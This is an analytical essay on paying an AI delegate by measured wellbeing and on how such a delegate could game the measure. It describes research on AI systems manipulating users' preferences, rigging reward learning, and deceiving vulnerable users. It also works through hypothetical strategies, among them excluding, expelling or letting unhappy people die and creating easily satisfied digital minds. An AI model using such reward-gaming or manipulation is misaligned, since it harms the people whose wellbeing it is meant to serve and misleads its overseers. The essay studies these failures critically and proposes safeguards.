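Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers often train an AI system with a *reward function*, a rule that scores each thing the system does, and they usually assume that the reward function representing a person's preferences stays fixed. In this model, that function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI can change the outside world, θ, or both, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times.

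In the simplest example, Bob either is or isn't a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at 0. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the content at +100.

Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Bob scores the first push toward conspiracy theories at −100, because it hasn't changed him yet, and each later push at 100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although at the start he wants it never to show him such content.

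Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about permanent changes to what a person wants. If her new wants allow a higher average score per step than her old wants ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however much it lowers the score at first. In Olson's theory, subjects benefit from a king who expects to reign for a long time, because patience restrains him from plundering them. But a patient delegate paid by wellbeing can also re-educate people and wait for higher scores to make up for the initial loss.

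Making the AI short-sighted doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait, for example, gets users' attention now but leaves them disillusioned later. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further avoids it.

### Which Bob should do the scoring

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI when people's wants can change. The table shows how each rule would apply to Bob if he starts as his ordinary self.

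| Rule | Wants used to score each action | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at that moment | Converts him, given three steps or more |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Converts him at once |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Those the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had by then without the AI | Leaves him alone |
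| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Bob's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Unanimity | Those of every possible Bob, none of whom may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone |

The first two rules reward manipulation. Scoring by final wants is worse because it leaves out ordinary Bob's objection. Looking back as a believer, he scores even the first push at +100. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after it has influenced them. A wellbeing stake follows the real-time rule, since people rate their satisfaction in each year's survey by the standards they hold that year.

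Scoring the AI by Bob's initial wants protects ordinary Bob but would trap him if he started as a believer in conspiracy theories. The AI would keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he stopped believing it, the AI would convert him again. Asking him every few years what he wants might not help, because a believer would ask for more.

Judging outcomes by people's initial wants can even drive people away from those wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, and his AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. Judged by his initial wants, the assistant should still keep him writing forever. Using wants that designers select as correct can have the same effect, and the designers also have to defend their selection.

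Three of the rules try to limit the AI's influence instead. The first has the AI score itself by the wants people would have had without it. People can still change their minds in their own time, but the AI has no reason to help them develop further, and it may still push Derek into poetry. The second forbids the AI from altering the course of people's wants at all, which in most of the examples means it can only do nothing. The third makes the AI myopic, so that it considers only immediate reward. This makes it less capable, and it still chooses to show people clickbait.

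The most cautious rule, unanimity, lets the AI change what Bob wants only if no version of him, before or after, would rather it had done nothing. Ordinary Bob objects to any conspiracy content, so the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit cases where the influence seems desirable. Suppose the content is treatment for alcoholism. The drinker dreads it and scores it at −100, but a few sessions later he values each one at +100. Unanimity forbids this treatment too, and no rule based only on the numbers can allow it while forbidding the conspiracy content.

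All this assumes the AI already knows every version of Bob and what would turn one into another. A real system would have to learn these things from people while it was influencing them.

### Learning that the learner can rig

An AI that has to find out what people want may be able to choose the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as her goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking rewards are easier to get. The child already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", so when she asks her mother, she learns nothing and in effect chooses her own goal.

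Now suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because she will then be judged by the banker's standard, which is easier, and 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet asking is certain to leave her worse off by either standard, since she gets 9 instead of 10 by the banker's and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

A learning process is *riggable* if the learner's behaviour affects, on average, which goal it ends up with. More exactly, let h be a complete history of actions and observations, π the learner's policy, and e(h) the average of the reward functions that the process might select after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards,

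Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The child's process is riggable, because the sum is the banker's goal if she asks her mother and the doctor's goal if she asks her father.

Even when the average is held steady, an agent can gain by changing its goal. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent whose side in a chess game depends on a coin toss. Its goal is for its own side to win, but before the toss it can change the goal to losing. Either way, the goal is equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore also define a stricter standard, an *uninfluenceable* process, in which the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect.

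The agent may also avoid learning altogether. In one simulation, both parents would have told it to become a doctor. It never asked them, so it remained half-committed to banking and went straight for the money, which earned it 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

A government that runs the schools and the media for twenty years and then asks people whether they are satisfied is in much the same position as the child. If it can raise people to want things that are cheap to supply, it will accept some waste to do so.

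Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to a situation the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, forging the note gains it nothing. Similarly, a delegate could be paid according to what people would have wanted if it had never taken power. After a year, it might be possible to estimate this from a similar country nearby that had no such delegate. After fifty years, nobody could say with much confidence what those people would have wanted. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. People who want to stay free to change their instructions to an AI therefore have to accept some risk that it will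 change what they want.

### What happens when approval is the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win users' approval. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every test. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who felt tempted by drugs or violence to give in, and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

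In one version of the therapy chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Somebody who looked only at average results would probably have missed the problem.

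The safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Harmful behaviour fell little even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to persuade customers that they didn't want to book. It might, for instance, ask whether someone really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

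The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, including attempts to change what customers want long enough to get a good rating. But because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the customers were software, it can't show whether real people's wants would stay changed.

OpenAI released a model to the public that behaved in a mildly similar way. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. This probably contributed to the problem, though several other changes may have too. Users who tried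 the update before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released it, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. The episode was too short to reveal much about people's lasting wants, but it shows that momentary approval can badly mislead a company that already knows about the risk.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it would do less to discourage influence they never regret. Bob's example suggests that a longer horizon could increase the reward for such influence.

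### How long a change lasts

Changes of opinion after a single conversation with an AI seem to fade, but not always completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political statements with a language model for about nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. Effects faded more in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where an AI moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first and by 1.9 at the follow-up. The effect of expert human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. People also gave more real money to charity when persuaded by the AI than by professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

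A delegate could talk to the same person repeatedly. Suppose it speaks to her once a month, moves her by 10 points each time, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next conversation. Eventually, she would be about 17 points from her starting position just after each conversation and about 7 points from it just before the next. If only 15% remains, the figures are about 12 and 2. Real people might tire of hearing the same case, but fading still protects them much less from a ruler who can keep repeating it than from a canvasser who calls once.

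These studies measured opinions and donations. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, come closer to measuring what people want. Working with OpenAI, they had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants' preferences about whom to discuss personal issues with shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the daily conversations turned personal.

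In separate experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Only people who had asked for the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. Those who had asked for a human didn't rate the AI as better, so their ratings of the conversations would have given little sign that their preferences had shifted towards it.

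It is hard to tell whether these people came to want something different or learned about something they already wanted. Someone who discovers that an AI listens better than she expected has gained information, and Sumner would not object. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more troubling change. In a three-week study with twelve sessions, flattering AI made people's other relationships feel harder and less rewarding. A company paid for each conversation might gain if its users found their friends tiresome. A delegate paid by life satisfaction would lose something, because people's friends also affect that score, so a broad measure offers some protection here.

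Williams and colleagues rewarded a model for approval from simulated people. Shi and colleagues studied real people but didn't train the AI to change them. Neither experiment shows how far an AI could change what real people want if its reward depended on doing so.

### The ferry and the counsellor

If people would approve afterwards of whichever way a delegate pushed them, their approval can't show that the change was legitimate. Parfit illustrates the problem with a choice between staying at home to read *King Lear* and going to a party, where he would be equally glad afterwards of either choice. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, but it lets a drinker who dreads treatment veto it.

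In *Premise one*, the AI researcher Nora Ammann (2023) starts from the claim that people's values are malleable. She proposes judging the legitimacy of a change in values by how far the person determines it, which doesn't require deciding whether the new value is good. A change is more legitimate if the person can see what is happening, steer it and turn back than if someone else controls it. This test works well for propaganda and education. It is less clear for an antidepressant, which can alter a patient's wants in ways the patient neither foresees nor steers, although most people would consider the change legitimate if the patient agreed to take the drug.

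Suppose the twenty islanders who score 3 are unhappy because they long to work on the mainland. A ferry would cost £1 million a year and raise each of their scores to 6. The delegate could instead spend £20,000 on an AI counsellor that talks to them every evening and helps them become content with island life, which would also raise their scores to 6. Either option would raise the island's mean from 6.2 to 6.8, and the delegate chooses the counsellor. All twenty agree to the counselling, and a year later none regrets it.

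The counselling passes the test of later approval, and the islanders also agreed to it beforehand. It also passes the unanimity rule, because they all preferred it to doing nothing, which is the comparison the rule uses. If the rule compared counselling with running a ferry instead, those who still longed for the mainland would object. For Sumner, the islanders' contentment is informed only if they know that the delegate could have run a ferry and why it didn't. On Ammann's test, much depends on whether they can stop the sessions, notice how the sessions are changing them and talk to people who disagree with the counsellor.

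A careful delegate could meet all these conditions and still leave the islanders without a ferry. Elster's fable suggests a more direct check, which is to lower the grapes and see whether the fox still refuses them. If the delegate offers the ferry and the counselling together, an islander who chooses the counselling isn't just making the best of being stuck. The delegate has to make this offer before the counselling begins, because after a year of evening conversations, a refusal to board the ferry might only show that the counselling had worked.

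Sometimes the delegate really can't afford a ferry. Counselling is then probably the best help available, and withholding it because it works by changing what people want would be cruel. On a rich island, though, the delegate can use the same counselling to avoid paying for a ferry.

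## Leaving the miserable out of the count

A delegate that doesn't want to pay for the ferry or the counsellor can stop surveying the twenty unhappy islanders. The remaining eighty have a mean of 7.0, which is higher than the 6.8 the delegate could get by making the twenty content. It could also raise the mean to 7.0 by leaving their houses off the surveyors' list, reclassifying them as people whose answers don't count, making the island so unpleasant for them that they move away, or letting them die.

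### People the surveyors never visit

Most omissions have innocent causes. Household surveys start from a list of addresses, so they leave out homeless people, nomads and anyone living in an institution. They also tend to miss people in slums, in unstable households and in places too dangerous to visit. Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* estimates that such surveys, and many censuses, miss about 250 million people worldwide, and says that these groups make up a large fraction of the poorest of the poor. The missing people were about 3.5% of the world's population at the time. If they would have scored three points lower than everyone else, including them would lower the world average by about 0.1 points.

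In a rich country the effect is smaller. The 2021 census of England and Wales found about a million people, or 1.7% of the population, living in communal establishments such as care homes, prisons and student halls. If they scored two points lower than everyone else, which is probably too pessimistic about the students, leaving them out would raise the average by 0.03. The main British wellbeing survey has covered about 150,000 people, according to the ONS, and the sampling error for a simple random sample of that size would be only about 0.005. So the omission could change the average by several times the sampling error, and interviewing more households would not correct it.

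Omissions matter most when looking for the people who are worst off. ONS (2018) tried to identify the people with the poorest wellbeing, those who gave poor ratings on all four of its questions, but it could not include care homes. A delegate could exploit this gap by moving unhappy people into institutions. If a country averaged 7.5, and the delegate moved 1% of adults, who averaged 3, from private homes into institutions, the measured national average would rise by about 0.045.

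People who refuse to answer are a bigger problem than people without an address. In October 2024 the survey's results lost their status as accredited official statistics because of trouble with response rates, sample sizes and weighting. ONS then paused its regular wellbeing release, according to a notice added to its *Personal well-being in the UK* (2023). Nobody was trying to flatter the government here either, but a delegate could deliberately lose unhappy respondents by making the survey tedious and sending few reminders.

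### Schools that choose who sits the test

No one has yet tested whether a government paid by its citizens' measured wellbeing would stop counting the miserable. The closest evidence comes from schools and hospitals that authorities rate by average results.

Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes a study by the economist David Figlio of 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years. Schools suspended two pupils in each incident, so Figlio could compare their punishments. In 60% of cases, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Schools always tended to punish low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the state tests. Figlio found that it grew only in the grades that took the tests, so spring weather or tired teachers are unlikely to explain it.

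A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that the trick would no longer work, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. Whether that is true depends on how the state measures improvement. If it compares this year's average with last year's, a school still gains by suspending weak pupils. If it follows each pupil's own progress, the school gains by suspending those it expects to progress slowly, who may not be the weak ones.

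Texas schools could exclude pupils less conspicuously, by placing them in special education and exempting them from the tests. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback compared how exemption rates changed in the 1990s for groups of pupils who mattered more or less to a school's rating, and found a moderate degree of strategic exemption. In *Accountability Texas-style* (2008), Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond report that elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers through special education exemptions, language exemptions and missing scores. The schools' gains on the state test did not show up on another test that carried no rewards. In high schools, tenth-grade scores rose as the number of ninth-graders who repeated the year or disappeared from school increased sharply. This is only an association, and some of those pupils would have left anyway.

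The exempted pupils seem to have suffered for it. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* followed Texas pupils into adulthood and found that the effect of the ratings depended on which rating a school was worried about. Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating became more likely to finish a four-year college course and earned more at 25. Schools hoping for a high rating seem mainly to have looked for ways to exempt their weakest pupils, who were later less likely to have completed college and earned less. A school that was failing most of its pupils could hardly exempt them all, but a good school could get a better rating by exempting a few. This suggests that paying a ruler or an AI by measured wellbeing is more likely to lead to the miserable being left out in a country where most people are already fairly content.

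### Surgeons who choose their patients

From December 1990 New York published the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and Pennsylvania did the same from November 1992. Both states soon had figures for individual surgeons too. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so in principle a surgeon had nothing to gain by turning away very sick patients. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that no database records, and can still improve his figures by refusing patients who are sicker than their records show.

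*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. It measured how ill patients were by their hospital stays and spending in the previous year. Bypass surgery is usually planned, so surgeons can decline to operate, but a heart attack is an emergency and the hospital generally takes whoever arrives. After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states were between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict. Heart attack patients did not become less ill in this way, so better health among the states' elderly people is unlikely to explain the change.

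Surgeons did more operations, and all of the extra ones went to healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, did worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also found a rise in deaths among them, but another did not.

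Report cards also did some good, since the sickest heart attack patients became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals. Earlier studies of New York found dramatic improvements in care, but Dranove and colleagues object that those studies examined only patients who had an operation, so they could not detect harm to patients surgeons turned away. Their study covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved later. A follow-up by Chen and Meinecke, discussed in Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), suggests that report cards affect patient selection only once the public can see them.

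Anyone paying a delegate by wellbeing might try a similar adjustment, such as expecting lower scores from regions with more illness. The delegate could still gain by removing people from the count who were unhappier than their records implied. Surgeons knew more than the state about the patients for one operation, and an AI system with access to people's messages and spending could know more than the payers about the whole population.

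### Driving people out

Early in the First World War, a British officer asked James Michael Curley, the mayor of Boston, for permission to recruit there. Curley told him to "take every damn one of them". Glaeser and Shleifer (2005) argue in *The Curley Effect* that he meant it. The city's poor Irish supported Curley and the richer Protestants of English descent voted against him, so his share of the vote rose when those Protestants left. For decades he spent public money on Irish neighbourhoods, let the others decay and insulted the people who lived in them.

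Suppose a city has 40 Irish voters, of whom 80% support the mayor, and 60 English voters, of whom 20% do. He gets 44% of the vote. If he taxes the English until half of them leave, he gets 54%. The taxes may ruin the city, but even if that loses him five percentage points of support in each group, he still gets 49%, more than he started with. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, some of the money he takes is always wasted, and his own supporters may end up poorer because they lose their employers. The strategy works when voters care a lot about a candidate's ethnicity, the other group moves easily and little money is wasted.

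This is nearly the opposite of Olson's theory, in which a ruler who expects to stay in power treats his subjects better. Curley's strategy appeals most to a politician who expects a long career, because driving people out takes years to work. The right to leave restrains a king who lives on taxes, because he fears losing subjects, but it didn't restrain Curley, who wanted some people to go. A delegate paid by average wellbeing would likewise gain by driving out everyone below the average, and the freer they were to leave, the easier it would be to get rid of them.

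The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, the slowest rate of any large American city, while the country's grew by 63.9%. But Americans were moving to suburbs everywhere, and Boston's were unusually close. The black share of Detroit's population rose from 43.7% to 75.7% between 1970 and 1990, mostly while Coleman Young was mayor, and his majorities grew too. Glaeser and Shleifer admit they can't be sure he meant to drive white residents out, since the car industry was declining and many whites were hostile to him from the start. Intent is clearest in Zimbabwe, where Robert Mugabe encouraged the seizure of white-owned farms after losing a referendum in 2000 and offered to help white citizens leave by "showing them the exit".

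Bhutan promoted Gross National Happiness and also lost a large part of its Nepali-speaking minority, but the dates don't support a connection between that loss and any happiness score. The fourth king began to speak of Gross National Happiness in the 1970s, as a principle rather than a score. A citizenship law of 1985 and a census in the south in 1988 led officials to reclassify many Nepali speakers as foreigners, in some cases because they could not produce a tax receipt from 1958. Protests and a crackdown followed in 1990, and over the next few years around 100,000 people, perhaps a sixth of the population, went into exile, most of them to refugee camps in Nepal. The government maintained that they were illegal immigrants or had left by choice. Refugees and human rights groups described expulsions, and forms that people signed under threat.

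Bhutan had no happiness index in 1990, so officials can't have been trying to raise one. The government's own explanations concerned immigration and national culture. Researchers in Bhutan ran the first surveys for an index in the late 2000s, and the first nationally representative survey took place in 2010. These surveys cover only people still living in the country. If the missing sixth would have scored two points lower than everyone else, their absence raises the average by a third of a point, even if the surveyors work honestly.

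### Deaths that improve the figures

Poverty statistics have a similar problem. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that when a poor person dies of poverty, poverty falls by all the usual measures. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that anyone who wants the highest average utility must recommend killing everybody below the mean.

A delegate paid by the mean can gain by letting miserable people die, without killing anyone. Suppose one of the islanders who score 3 falls ill and treatment would save her. If she lives, the island's mean stays at 6.2, and if she dies, it rises to 6.23. The delegate would therefore be paid less if it treated her than if it let her die. It would earn more by closing the clinic in the poorest village, and it could present the closure as a saving.

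Baland, Decerf and Cassan calculate in *Too young to die* that leaving early deaths out of the figures understated total deprivation in the world in 2014 by at least 30%, and that including them substantially changes the ranking of countries.

Adding life expectancy to the index isn't enough to solve the problem, as Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012) explain in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*. A famine lowers life expectancy at once, so the index gets worse. In the following years, though, life expectancy recovers and the index describes only the survivors, who were better off to begin with. A delegate would therefore be penalised once but rewarded every year. On the island, losing the twenty adds 0.8 to the mean for as long as the delegate stays in office, so a patient delegate would accept quite a large fine.

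### Keeping everyone on the list

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose a remedy: choose a normal lifespan, such as 80 years, and count everybody born within that period, whether or not they are still alive. Suppose a village always has one poor resident and one rich one. The rich live to 80 and the poor to 40, and each person who dies is replaced by a newborn with the same income. In an ordinary survey, half the village is poor. But for each poor person alive, another has died who would still be alive with a normal lifespan, so the adjusted figure is two thirds.

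The equivalent for a wellbeing stake is a *fixed roster*, a rule that everyone listed at the start stays in the count, even if they later die or leave. If the delegate gets rid of the twenty islanders, the payers still divide the total by 100 and count the missing twenty as zeros. The mean then falls from 6.2 to 5.6, as it did under Layard and De Neve's rule, so the delegate no longer gains by removing them.

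The roster also removes the gain from reclassifying people, as long as the delegate can't edit it. Bhutan's census shows how easily officials can decide that someone never belonged on a list. The payers would need to write the roster before the delegate takes power and keep a copy that the delegate can't reach.

### What score to give the dead

Zero is only one possible score for a person who has died. Lefebvre and colleagues face the same choice when they assign incomes to people who died early. If they use the incomes these people had while alive, old-age poverty in Belgium rises by about one percentage point. They prefer to give everyone who died early, rich or poor, the *welfare-neutral* income, at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. Poverty then rises by six or seven points, so the choice of income matters much more than the decision to count the dead.

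A wellbeing measure could likewise give the dead a neutral score, the point at which a life is neither better nor worse than none. This seems the fairest choice, but it brings back the incentive to kill. If k people who score s die and the payers enter each at v, in a count of n, the mean changes by

k(v − s)/n

so the delegate gains whenever v is higher than s. The table applies this to the twenty islanders who score 3, with the neutral point at 4.

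| How the payers treat the twenty after their deaths | Island's mean | Change from 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 7.0 | +0.8 |
| Enter them at a neutral 4 | 6.4 | +0.2 |
| Enter them at their last score, 3 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Enter them at 0 | 5.6 | −0.6 |

Counting the dead islanders at a neutral score reduces the gain from killing them by three-quarters but doesn't remove it. Counting them at their last score removes the gain, but the delegate then loses nothing when they die and saves whatever it was spending on their care. The delegate has a reason to keep everyone alive only if the dead are given a score lower than any living person reports. If that score is zero, the delegate still has no reason to keep alive someone who already scores 0.

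The belief that lives below the neutral score of 4 are worse than nothing doesn't justify the delegate's incentive. A person who answers 3 to a question about satisfaction hasn't asked to die, and most such people would be horrified to learn how the payers had interpreted the answer. Even if a few would prefer death, nobody should want a ruler to profit from deciding which ones.

Using zero also has drawbacks. It makes a year of life at 3 worth as much as raising three people by a point each for a year, so the delegate may spend too much on prolonging lives and too little on improving them. Layard accepts much the same exchange when he values a typical year of life at 7.5 points. The delegate would also resist letting a dying patient refuse treatment, since every extra month of life raises its pay. Payers could reasonably use a neutral score to plan a health service and zero to pay the delegate.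 They would still need laws against killing and rights to refuse treatment for the cases that neither figure handles well.

Ordinary deaths are another difficulty, because if the payers count everyone who dies as a zero forever, the mean falls every year, however well the delegate governs. Kanbur and Mukherjee's lifespan of 80 years avoids this by removing people from the count at 80. If the payers did the same when measuring wellbeing, however, the delegate would gain nothing by helping an 81-year-old. If they instead kept the living in the count after 80 and dropped only the dead, the delegate would again gain when an unhappy old person died. It may be better to deduct only for deaths beyond an actuary's forecast for people of the same age and health, made before the delegate took over. Such forecasts become less reliable with time, and a delegate could still arrange for the expected deaths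 to fall on the least happy.

### Leaving, arriving and being born

Emigrants shouldn't be entered at zero, because the delegate would then have good reason to close the border. The payers could survey them abroad instead. If the twenty islanders move to the mainland and score 7 there, the roster's mean is 7.0, so a delegate that helps them go earns as much as it would by dropping them. If they end up in a camp and score 1, the mean falls to 5.8. This works fairly well for people who wanted to go. But if the delegate forced people out, their good scores years later would pay it for expelling them, so the payers might refuse to credit any gain after a forced departure.

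Immigration creates the opposite problem. Suppose a refugee scores 2 at home and would score 5 on the island. She gains three points by coming, but if she joins the count, she lowers a mean of 6.2, and the delegate has a reason to turn her away. The payers could keep newcomers in a separate account and credit the delegate with each one's improvement since arrival. The delegate would then want their first scores to be as low as possible, so someone else should take them. (Open admission also lets a delegate pick, or create, newcomers who are easy to please.)

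A roster closed to new members would be empty within about a century, so children have to join it, and this gives the delegate an interest in who becomes a parent. If the twenty unhappy islanders have ten children who each grow up to score 4, the mean falls from 6.2 to 6.0. A delegate could prevent this by making family life difficult for the poor, and the roster wouldn't reveal it because children who were never born are never listed. Layard and De Neve's planners can ignore a policy's effect on births, but that effect changes a delegate's pay, so the delegate can't be relied on to ignore it. Payers could compare each year's children with a forecast based on their parents' circumstances. A poor family's child who scored 4 would then count in the delegate's favour if the forecast had been lower.

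Finally, some people on the roster will be alive but impossible to find, or will refuse to answer. The payers don't know these people's scores, but each must lie between 0 and 10, which limits the true mean. If 98% of the roster answers and averages 6.2, the mean for everyone must lie between 6.08 and 6.28. Paying the delegate by the lower figure counts every missing person as a zero, which gives the delegate a reason to find them. Most surveys have much lower response rates. With 60% answering, the limits are 3.7 and 7.7, and a delegate paid by the lower one could earn as much by persuading one more person in a hundred to respond as by raising every respondent's score by a tenth of a point. The delegate might also start to punish people who refused. The payers could instead send their own interviewers to find and question a random tenth of the people who didn't answer, and use the results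 to estimate the rest.

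## Creating beings that are easy to satisfy

If new people can join the roster, the delegate has a reason to choose who they are. The mildest way is immigration. The delegate could raise the island's mean from 6.2 to 7.1 by giving visas to 100 cheerful mainlanders who score 8, even if they were no happier on the island than at home. If the mainland also had a delegate paid by wellbeing, the two would soon compete for the same cheerful people.

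The delegate could also raise measured wellbeing through births, by paying contented couples to have more children or, if anyone learned to predict temperament from embryos, by helping parents select those likely to grow into cheerful adults. But people are slow and expensive to raise, and they don't stay pleased for long. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that evolution shaped pleasure and pain to promote reproduction, so boredom and tolerance soon dull most enjoyments. They also suspect that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, and no single meal helps it reproduce by as much.

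Someone designing a *digital mind*, a mind that runs as software, could leave these limits out. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than any human, and describe nine ways to make one. Software is quick to copy and cheap to run. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a brain and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It could have wants that are easy to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist or for someone to press a certain red button once. In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

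### What the delegate earns from newcomers

If m newcomers who each score s join n people whose mean score is M, the mean changes by m(s − M)/(n + m) and the total changes by ms. The mean therefore rises only if the newcomers score above it, but the total rises if they score anything above zero. Adding a thousand beings that each score 1 would raise the total by 1,000 points, while raising all 100 islanders to a perfect 10 would add only 380.

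Adding contented beings also weakens the delegate's reason to look after the people who were already there. With 900 new minds that score 10, the mean is 9.62, and the islanders are a tenth of those measured. Raising every islander's score by a point then adds 0.1 to the mean instead of a full point. If every islander fell to 0, the mean would still be 9.0.

If the measure is total wellbeing, raising each islander's score by one point still adds 100 points, but the islanders have to compete with the newcomers for money. The ferry would add 60 points for £1 million a year. If a contented digital mind costs £100 a year to run, the same money pays for 10,000 of them, and at 9 points each they add 90,000 points.

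Because the survey scale stops at 10, the delegate earns no more for a mind capable of extreme bliss than for an ordinary cheerful one. The delegate would earn the most by creating enormous numbers of whatever thing answers 10 and takes the fewest resources to make.

### Whether more happy beings make a better world

The islanders have little reason to think any of this benefits them. But the newcomers' lives may matter too, and philosophers disagree about whether adding happy lives makes the world better.

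The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, who gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Anyone who wants the greatest total happiness seems obliged to give the monster everything. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, thought this a poor objection, because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours, and nobody can imagine such a life. He instead compared ten billion people who have excellent lives with a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living, with nothing bad in them and little good except "muzak and potatoes". If the second population is large enough, it contains more happiness, so on the total view it is better. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. A delegate that adds a thousand beings at 1 is moving towards this second kind of population.

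One reader of Shulman and Bostrom objects, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that they seem to conflate a utility monster with a large crowd. The difference matters because most people already accept that the needs of many can outweigh the needs of a few, but a single being whose needs outweighed everyone else's would be something new.

Parfit found a route to the Repugnant Conclusion that doesn't depend on the total view, so rejecting that view isn't enough to avoid it. In a short version of his argument, 100 people each have a wellbeing of 8, where 0 marks a life barely worth living. Another 100 people, each at 4, live across an ocean nobody has crossed. Their lives are well worth living and they harm no one, so it is hard to say that their existence makes the world worse. If all 200 had 7 instead, the worse-off half would gain 3 each,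 the better-off half would lose 1 each, and the inequality would be gone, which looks like an improvement. So 200 people at 7 seem no worse than 100 people at 8, although many would have said the opposite at the start. Parfit gives a longer version in which every step is an improvement and the last step is the vast drab population. He tentatively replied that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, might make the world worse however much other people gained, but he admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy to him.

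*In Defence of Repugnance* argues that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion and distrust the intuition against it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains the appeal of this view in *Population axiology*. Several theorems show that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition people find compelling, and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives resolves the conflict in all of these theorems.

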